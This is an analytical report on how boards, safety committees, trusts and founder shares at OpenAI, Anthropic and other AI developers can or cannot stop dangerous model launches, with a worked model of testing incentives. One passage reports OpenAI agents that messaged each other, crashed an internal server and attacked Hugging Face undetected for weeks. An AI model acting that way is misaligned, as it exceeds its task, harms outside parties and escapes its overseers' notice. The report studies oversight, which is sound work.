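In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now works on testing frontier models for the US government. In that government role, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. If none of the 2024 members has left, the committee now has five members, at least two of whom could understand a technical test report without help.

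### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, under the Foundation's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have objected. Each agreed not to in return for commitments from OpenAI, several of which concern the committee.

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on October 27 is the more detailed of the two published texts. It lets the committee require "mitigation measures", up to and including a halt to the release of a model or AI system, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee could therefore block a model that scored below every capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, even if the Safety Advisory Group had recommended release and Altman had approved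 it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power in almost the same words.

The committee's power over internal use and training is less clear. It oversees safety practices in both development and deployment, and a pause in training could reasonably count as a mitigation measure. But a halt to release is the most drastic measure mentioned in either text. A committee that wanted to keep a model away from OpenAI's own staff might first have to establish that it has the authority to do so.

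A separate paragraph of the Californian memorandum could matter more. It called for a contract between OpenAI's company and its nonprofit giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If a launch is such an action, OpenAI cannot release a model until the committee agrees. If the contract covers only safety procedures, the launch can proceed unless the committee orders a halt. The advocacy project Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". Outsiders have not seen the contract, and OpenAI has not published the board resolution of September 15, 2024 that first set out the committee's authority.

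Kolter has described the committee's powers more modestly. He told reporters in late 2025 that it could "request delays of model releases until certain conditions are met", according to UNB, and that the agreements largely confirmed the authority it already had, according to Fortune (2025). Requesting a delay is weaker than requiring one. "Request" may only be a director's polite word for an order, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens when management refuses a request.

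The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security questions, and to disregard shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations, under which directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests. A director can therefore vote for a delay without having to show that it will benefit shareholders financially. A chief executive could still argue that a fast launch serves the mission, for instance because the model will speed up medical research or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead.

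OpenAI cannot end the California memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The Foundation's board can still change the committee's authority, provided the Foundation gives the attorney general advance notice of any material change. The attorney general would then have time to object in public or in court, but the memorandum gives them no explicit right to veto the change.

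### Notice, information and time

In 2024, OpenAI committed to brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, but it did not define "major" or set a minimum number of days between briefing and launch. An executive could comply by presenting a reassuring summary the evening before launch. In later testimony, Kolter mentioned a "final review", which suggests that in practice the committee sees models earlier than that.

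The committee at OpenAI gets most of its information from management. It receives briefings from company leadership, regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. This engagement is valuable because a test team can raise doubts that a memo left out, but OpenAI has not said whether executives are present.

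As chair, Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the directors receive, including any information about safety. These rights are broad, but they depend on what management tells the directors. If the chief executive withholds a finding from them, this provision gives Kolter no right to see documents about it.

Another clause could help the committee gather information itself. It requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and technical support that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On a plain reading, the Foundation could demand access to an unreleased model and a few engineers to test it for the committee.

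Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had used this right to build an oversight staff, although it had hired people to run its grant programs. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not reflect his view of the committee. Still, five part-time members without their own staff would find it hard to challenge a hundred-page test report. They could ask good questions but would probably rely on the company's employees for answers.

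The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests how slowly bad news can travel inside OpenAI. In May, a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what it meant. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI realized that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face about a week after it happened, and only after Hugging Face had publicly reported it.

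It is not publicly known when the committee heard about any of this. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. In a September 9 letter to Altman, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had informed the committee of the breaches, and whether it had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. The episode was an incident rather than a launch, and the people closest to it did not recognize its importance for weeks. There may therefore have been little to report until July, but a committee cannot act on a warning unless someone passes it up from three levels below.

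The committee's members also have other jobs. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Christiano has a government post. Their limited time matters less if a launch needs their agreement, because they can withhold it until they have finished reading. If they instead have to order a halt, they need to finish reading before the launch date set by management.

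### Two delays and no known reversal

When reporters asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever used its power, he declined to answer. He answered under oath on May 12, 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which also caused delays, and that management had not pushed back.

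This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects launches. It shows that members are willing to delay a product and can do so over an unanswered question, without having to win a confrontation. The testimony does not identify the models, the length of the delays or the concerns behind them, so it is hard to tell whether the delays involved serious risks, such as biological weapons, or brief waits for missing paperwork.

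The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because the testimony fits two explanations. Management may accept the committee's authority so fully that it sees no point in arguing. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept, and how management would respond to a request for three months is still unknown.

No board or board committee at a frontier developer is publicly known to have overturned a launch decision that management had already made. Kolter's two delays come closest, but he spoke of requests and did not say that the chief executive had first approved the launches. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Management may well have made that choice itself, in which case the board had no launch decision to reverse.

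No board is known to have reversed a decision, but that is weak evidence that boards are powerless. A chief executive who expects the directors to object will usually fix the problem or postpone the launch before asking them, so an effective board would rarely have to overrule the chief executive. Companies also have little reason to publicize such disputes. Kolter's two delays became public only because a lawyer asked about them in court, seven months after the agreements with the attorneys general.

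OpenAI could make the committee's work much easier to judge by reporting its part in each major launch. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model with the Critical cybersecurity finding. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published for that launch, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but it does not mention the committee. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the committee approved the launch, asked for changes or even received a briefing.

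### November 2023: a board that used its power and lost

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It had the legal authority to do so. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, its directors answered to no shareholders, and four of the six voted for the dismissal. The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it and that this had made its job harder, but it gave no examples.

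Staff, investors and Microsoft, the company's largest backer, pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any employee who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, though as a director he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat, and he now serves on the Safety and Security Committee.

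The directors had reasons for their decision and plenty of time to consider it, but they had not prepared the staff or investors, whose cooperation they turned out to need. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

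People disagree about how far safety was involved. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, had led to the dismissal. In a podcast interview that May, Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. Both accounts could be accurate, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety, whether or not a particular product is dangerous.

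At the trial, Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a governance expert testifying for Musk's side, said that a board could not accept such conduct and could properly dismiss a chief executive who was not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. His answer assumed that the allegations were true.

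On one reading, the episode shows that a board has little real power over a popular chief executive. The directors formally controlled the company, but its value lay in employees who could leave within days and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. The main penalty for ignoring a board's order to delay a launch is dismissal, so if the board could not make a dismissal last a week, a chief executive might reasonably doubt that it would enforce such an order.

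Others draw a narrower lesson from how the board acted. The board surprised nearly everyone, gave a vague reason and had no permanent successor ready. Employees who heard no evidence of wrongdoing had little cause to side with four directors against the person who had hired them. On this view, a board that published a clear finding and explained why it was acting might have kept much of the staff on its side. One could also see the staff's revolt as a healthy check on directors who were accountable to nobody.

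The narrower reading seems more useful for judging launches, because employees lose much less from a delay than from a dismissal. They keep their jobs, their shares and their chief executive, and some of them will have worried about the model themselves. OpenAI's directors can also now cite a written agreement with two states when they order a halt, which their predecessors could not. But November 2023 suggests that the board's power has a limit. It can probably win a dispute over a delay of a few weeks. If it wanted to stop a flagship model for a year, and the chief executive, staff and investors all opposed it, it might be in much the same position as in 2023.

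The overlap between OpenAI's two boards makes such a dispute even harder. In September 2026, by Not For Private Gain's count, Altman and every other director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards that summer, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment appears to fulfill that promise, since he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Based on the known membership, a majority of the committee would still owe duties to both organizations.

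### OpenAI Ireland's board

A third OpenAI board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, has a formal role in safety. This subsidiary provides OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for following the EU's code of practice for them. Under the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Irish directors therefore oversee risks far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths. Their remit also includes manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model.

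OpenAI's framework gives the board no part in approving a launch. OpenAI presents material changes to the framework to the board and the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and publishes the changes with reasons within 30 days. In September 2024, OpenAI had proposed a larger role for the committee, which would have approved a single safety framework.

The Irish directors might still have some leverage, because their company bears the legal responsibility in Europe. They could in principle refuse to offer a model there until the risk assessment satisfied them. But a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, and a refusal would at most keep the model out of one market. They would be unlikely to resist a launch that OpenAI's leadership and the Safety and Security Committee had both accepted.

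### Boards at other developers

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the board see a launch decision and the findings behind it in advance but gave it no set time to reply, so directors who objected would have had to act quickly. Version 3.0 requires the board's approval only for a Risk Report that relies partly on marginal risk. To reverse a decision on any other launch, directors would have to use their general power over the company's management. Anthropic's policy has no counterpart to the Californian clause that lets a committee halt a release the framework permits.

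| Board or committee | Receives findings before a launch? | Must approve the launch? | Could it stop one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, for major releases | Possibly, under an unpublished contract | Yes, even if the framework permits the launch |
| OpenAI Ireland | Not stated | No such role stated | Perhaps in the EU |
| Anthropic | Yes, under version 2.2 | Only a Risk Report that relies partly on marginal risk | Yes, through its general powers |
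| Microsoft | Unclear | No, executives make the final decision | Yes, through its general powers |
| Alphabet | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, through its general powers |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, through its general powers |

The boards of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft oversee very large businesses in which a new AI model is one product among many. Like any board, they could order management to hold a model back. But without a rule that dangerous findings must be reported to the board, directors might not learn of a problem in time to prevent the launch.

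## Who can replace the board: oversight trusts and controlling shareholders

Directors who refuse to stop a dangerous launch can lose their seats, but rarely soon enough to affect that launch. Whoever appoints them must first hear of the finding, then persuade them or recruit replacements. New directors must read the evidence, then meet and vote. If each of these four steps takes a week, a model due out in three weeks will launch first. The people who appoint directors also cannot give them orders. A Delaware director must use independent judgment, and one chosen for caution may read the test results and decide that the launch is fine.

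The power to appoint directors matters more over a longer period. Frontier developers release several models a year, so a change of directors in March can affect most of that year's launches. A new board may also be able to withdraw a model that has already launched. A chief executive who knows that the directors answer to a cautious body may drop a risky plan before the board sees it. This last effect could be the largest, but there would be almost no public evidence of it.

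### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in September 2023, has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026). Unless the unpublished trust agreement adds other rules, Anthropic's chief executive can't remove a critical trustee by letting their term lapse, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can do this to a member of its Safety Advisory Group. But Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

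Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares. A trustee therefore gains nothing when a successful launch raises the share price, but could lose a well-paid post by annoying the other trustees.

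Four people held seats in late October 2026, and the fifth seat was vacant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
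- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Kahn (2026) reported on October 21, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, that Stubbs had just joined. Half of the trustees had therefore served for five months or less.

The Trust began with a minority of the board. Anthropic planned in 2023 for its seats to increase as time passed and the company raised money, until it elected a majority within four years. It now has the right to fill four of the seven seats. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who joined Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Jay Kreps. (That the Trust chose Liddell is loops's inference, since the other seats were accounted for.)

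Kreps resigned in May, and by October 7 the Trust had not replaced him, although it had the right to choose a majority of directors. That left the board with three directors chosen by the Trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have won if the Trust's directors had opposed the other three over a launch that autumn.

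### What the Trust hears before a launch

The Trust can now be less sure of being notified of findings. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust saw the evidence before Anthropic went ahead. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic sends the Trust each Risk Report promptly after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and does not tie them to launches.

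The Trust receives regular briefings on training, capability tests and safeguards, which Anthropic made a formal requirement in April 2026. But the policy sets no minimum period between a briefing and a launch, so a trustee could learn of a dangerous biological capability months before the launch or the day after.

The charter that loops examined also entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. An ordinary launch, in which customers use a model on Anthropic's servers, probably doesn't count as a transfer.

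Trustees who doubt what management tells them can ask for an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. An outside review may be more useful than another briefing to a body with few technical members. But it is slow, since reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic does not have to delay the launch for it.

### Approval of marginal-risk reports

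Version 3.4 kept the Trust's one direct power over findings. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need to approve it.

Williams and Freund describe the version 3.0 rule as covering decisions based "partly" on marginal risk. In version 3.4, partial reliance only requires Anthropic to explain in the report how it compares with competitors, and only if Anthropic also judges the industry's overall risk to be high. If the comparison helped the case for a launch a little, the Trust would read about it but would not get a vote.

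Where the rule applies, the trustees can refuse without finding a new director or winning a board vote, and the decision lacks the required approval until they agree. Management has several ways to avoid needing that approval. Anthropic has not specified who judges whether marginal risk played a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means. Executives who expected a refusal could argue instead that their safeguards keep the risk low whatever competitors do. The trustees would see that argument in the report and could object, but they could no longer veto the decision.

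Another weakness is that Anthropic can launch a model between two Risk Reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analyzed, it publishes a separate analysis of the new model's risks, but the policy doesn't mention the Trust's approval for that analysis.

Anthropic's board can also change the rule, because it must consult the Trust before amending the policy but does not need the Trust's consent. Trustees who lost their veto this way could replace the directors they had elected, but that would again take time.

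### The founders' 50.1 percent

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The filing gave the Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders, power alongside the Trust. The LLC holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, and it controls the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

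| Class of share | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
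| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1 percent and the Trust's four of seven board seats can't be compared directly because they apply to different decisions. The founders have more say when shareholders vote on a merger, for example, while the Trust has more say over who sits on the board, which hires the chief executive.

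Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg also reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company. On that basis, the founders together own roughly 10 percent. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would reduce their stake to about 2 percent but wouldn't reduce their control, because the special share's voting power doesn't depend on how many shares they own. The pledge weakens their financial motive to rush a launch, but it also means they would bear little of the loss from a costly mistake.

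No single founder controls the special share. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. The share ceases to exist once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

The founders had never had extra votes before and wanted protection from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. The arrangement prevents investors who are angry about a delayed launch from voting the founders out, but it offers no protection if the founders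 themselves want to launch too early.

From the start, Anthropic's design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, although the company did not publish the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees could therefore decide a long dispute between the founders and the Trust. Many own shares and admire the founders, but many also joined because they worry about dangerous AI, so their votes are hard to predict.

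### If the Trust wants a launch stopped and the founders do not

Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a model in 21 days, and tests suggest it could help novices make a biological weapon. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer think the safeguards are good enough, and all seven founders agree, but the trustees don't. The case for launching doesn't rely on marginal risk, so Anthropic doesn't need the Trust's approval to launch.

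Anthropic's trustees have to work through the company's directors. Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, which is too simple for a case like this one.

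They can telephone those directors the same day. If all four of the Trust's seats are filled and those directors vote together, they win four to three. The board could hold a special meeting within days. Directors can also act in writing without a meeting, but Delaware law then requires them to be unanimous, so the three opponents could insist on a meeting. The board could dismiss a chief executive who ignored the result, but it would face the kind of trouble OpenAI's board faced in November 2023.

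A majority of one holds only if every director in it votes the same way. If each of the four directors has an 80 percent chance of siding with the trustees, and they decide independently, all four will do so about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Directors who read the same evidence and talk to one another will tend to agree, so the actual chance would be higher, but it could not exceed 80 percent.

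If one of the four refuses, the Trust can remove that director and elect another. The paperwork might take a day, but the Trust needs a candidate who will join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies during a dispute and vote against its founders within two weeks. Kreps's seat stayed empty for more than four months in calmer conditions. A list of candidates who had already agreed to serve would let the Trust act much faster, but nobody outside knows whether it has one.

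The founders can't use their 50.1 percent to remove the Trust's directors, and shareholders don't vote on launches. The founders' main advantage is that Dario Amodei is the chief executive, so the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it. He could also bring the date forward. The founders could ask employees to help them curb the Trust through a shareholder vote. But Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholder meeting, and a listed company usually needs several weeks to prepare one, so the vote would probably come after the launch date. The threat of a vote could have an effect sooner if trustees held back for fear of losing their powers the following spring.

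These are rough estimates of how long each move would take:

| Situation | Next move | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four Trust-elected directors want to stop the launch | The board votes | A few days |
| One of them disagrees, or one seat is vacant | The Trust elects a new director, then the board votes | One to two weeks with a candidate ready, otherwise months |
| Marginal risk plays a major role in the decision | The Trust withholds its approval | None |
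| The founders want to curb the Trust | Founders and employees vote | Several weeks or more |

The Trust could therefore stop this launch in time only if it heard about it early and had a full set of directors who agreed with it. The prospectus does little to ensure that the decision would reach the board in the first place. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to refer decisions about dangerous models to the directors.

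### Whether the Trust is a real check

No launch is publicly known to have changed because of the Trust. Its critics also say that outsiders can't verify its independence. In October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. If it does, the Trust could have much less control over the board than four seats out of seven suggest.

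Mowshowitz instead complains that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The list of trustees supports him. The four know a great deal about health charities, defense, central banking and physics, but none built a career in AI safety. Trustees can choose a sensible director without knowing how to run a biology test, but they need to recognize when a reassuring account of such a test is wrong. Frazier finds the arrangement fascinating but calls its reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

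Anthropic replies that the Trust was meant to choose directors who will balance profit against the mission, and to advise, but not to manage the company. On this view, the Trust is a backstop, so one would expect it to be inactive most of the time. If it intervened in every launch, it would duplicate the board's work with less information.

That is a fair account of the design, and it explains why a lack of visible interventions proves little, but it doesn't explain the empty board seat. A backstop has to be in place before anyone needs it, and for several months in 2026 the Trust lacked the votes to win a divided board. The new powers over external review count in Anthropic's favor because they let trustees check a finding themselves. The better test will be how quickly the Trust fills vacancies and whether anyone can show that it has refused something management wanted.

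The stock market listing makes the question more pressing. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that new pressure to deliver profits will test the company's commitment to its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust will effectively run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trustees chosen over the next few years may therefore matter more than the current ones.

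### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger right on paper. It owns 26 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, as the agreement with California's attorney general confirms. It doesn't have to persuade directors elected by someone else, and no founders' shares carry competing rights.

The nonprofit's power to replace the company's board is weak because so many directors sit on both boards. If the company's directors approved a dangerous launch, many of the same people would have to change their minds and vote, as nonprofit directors, to dismiss themselves. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, are separate from the directors they choose. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the settlement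 better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

For a single launch, the Foundation's power to appoint directors matters less than its Safety and Security Committee's power to order a halt without replacing anyone. Anthropic's Trust has no equivalent power to halt a launch outside the marginal-risk rule.

### Founders who control the vote

Elsewhere, a founder often has the power to replace the board, which is now common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

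Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds more than half of the company's votes while owning less than 15 percent of its shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares his position with that of Anthropic's founders, but Zuckerberg alone can replace the whole board. If Meta's directors voted to make him hold back a model, he could remove them soon afterward.

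Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He runs SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 with a share structure that gave him extra votes. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither is chief executive, so they could in principle check the person who is. But they answer to no outside body and have a very large financial interest in the result.

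| Developer | Who can replace most of the directors | Is that person or body separate from management? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Partly, because the two boards overlap |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No |
| xAI, as part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | No |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Partly, since both are directors but neither is chief executive |

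Founder control can also make caution easier. A founder who took a finding seriously could delay a flagship model for a year without investors being able to remove them, while an ordinary chief executive might be fired for it. At Meta and xAI, whether a finding blocks a launch therefore depends heavily on one person's view of the danger, and nobody else inside the company has the votes to overrule that person if they are wrong.

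## How the decision-maker's incentives shape what gets tested

Nobody can act on a finding that the test team never made. The executives who decide on launches usually also control the team's budget and deadlines, and they have a say in which dangers it looks for. An executive who would rather not see a finding may therefore be able to prevent it with a cheaper test or a shorter deadline, without having to hide anything. There will often be a respectable reason for either choice.

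The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision-maker knows a test result beforehand. It is zero if no possible result would change the decision, so a test can be very valuable to the public but worthless to the person who orders it.

### A worked example

A developer can launch a new model now, which is worth 100, or add safeguards and launch it later, which is worth 80 and causes no harm. The model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, launching now causes harm of 500. A free and perfect test would show whether the model is dangerous.

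A recipient who bears all the harm would wait rather than launch the model untested, because launching untested is worth 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50 on average and waiting is worth 80. With the test, the recipient launches now if the model is safe and waits if it is dangerous, which is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98 on average. The test is therefore worth 98 − 80 = 18 to this recipient.

Few executives are in that position, because most victims of a biological attack would have no connection with the company. Suppose the recipient gets the full benefit of a launch but bears only a tenth of the harm, which comes to 50 if the model is dangerous. With a 10% chance of danger, launching untested is now worth 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 95, so the recipient launches. A bad test result would still change the decision, since launching a model known to be dangerous is worth 50 and waiting is worth 80. Testing first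 is again worth 98, which is 3 more than launching untested.

A recipient who bears 2 percent of the harm loses only 10 if the model is dangerous. Launching without a test is worth 99 to this recipient, and launching after a bad result is still worth 90, more than waiting is worth. The recipient therefore launches whatever the test shows and gains nothing from it.

If a rule now forces the developer to wait for safeguards after a bad result, the recipient who bears 2 percent of the harm can expect 98 with the test and 99 without it, and so gains by skipping it. But when all the harm is counted, skipping the test reduces the expected value of the decision from 98 to 50.

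| Share of the harm the recipient bears | Best choice without a test | Expected value without a test | Gain from testing | Gain if a bad result forces safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Wait | 80 | 18 | 18 |
| 10% | Launch now | 95 | 3 | 3 |
| 2% | Launch now | 99 | 0 | −1 |

The turning point is a share of 4 percent, where the recipient's part of the harm (20) equals the cost of waiting.

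The example assumes that the recipient goes by averages, knows the probabilities and gets the whole benefit of the launch. It also assumes that the safeguards work perfectly and that the result affects only this decision. The last assumption is doubtful, because the public and the courts may judge an executive who ignored a warning more harshly than one who never had it. If a bad result raised the recipient's share of the harm from 2 to 10 percent, then even with no rule in place, the recipient would wait after seeing one and would again be better off by 1 without the test. But the share need not be financial, and an executive who would be horrified to have contributed to an attack may behave like someone who bears most of the harm.

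Real tests also make errors. Suppose the test misses one dangerous model in five and raises a false alarm for one safe model in ten. An alarm then means a 47 percent chance of danger. The test is worth 6.6 to a recipient who bears all the harm and 0.6 to one who bears a tenth. Under the rule, testing now leaves the recipient who bears 2 percent worse off by 2.6, mostly because false alarms delay safe models. If false alarms rise to one in five, even the recipient who bears a tenth of the harm will launch despite an alarm. Test errors therefore do the most damage when the decision-maker bears little of the harm.

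### Why costly thresholds discourage findings

Anthropic described a similar problem when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause. As Williams and Freund summarize it, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He thought that declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed could badly damage the company and do little visible good for the public. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, so the account supports his own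 side of the argument. Still, employees rarely say publicly that their company's risk assessments were under this kind of pressure.

Karnofsky's remedy is to stop tying the risk assessment to a requirement to halt. Under the new policy, a Risk Report describes the level of risk, whatever it is, and he expects it to be easier to be honest when a particular conclusion doesn't force the company to stop.

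But dropping the consequence also means the finding has less effect. In the worked example, a recipient who bears 2 percent of the harm has no reason to avoid the test once the rule is gone, but launches even if the test finds danger. The expected value for everyone together is 50, the same as when nobody tested. An honest finding helps the public only if somebody acts on it, perhaps a regulator, a customer or the board, and Williams and Freund expect a candid report to provoke less reaction than a pause. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, the director of METR, likes the emphasis on transparent reporting but worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a clear line accepts a little more risk each time.

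Some critics doubt that the old rule was ever much of a threat. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has not committed itself to pausing if its leadership can change the commitment at any time. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that commitments triggered by test results do not work, and he expects even Anthropic to rely on informal judgment when a model reaches a dangerous level. But the pressure Karnofsky describes would be hard to explain if everyone at Anthropic had thought the company could break the rule without consequences.

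A developer can also reduce the incentive by making safeguards cheaper. If a later launch with safeguards were worth 95 instead of 80, the recipient who bears 2 percent of the harm would wait after a bad result and gain 0.5 from the test. Anthropic's experience fits this. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without proof that they were necessary, and says it could do so at a reasonable cost. Karnofsky felt the pressure over higher thresholds, which called for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that in time without a pause or something close to one.

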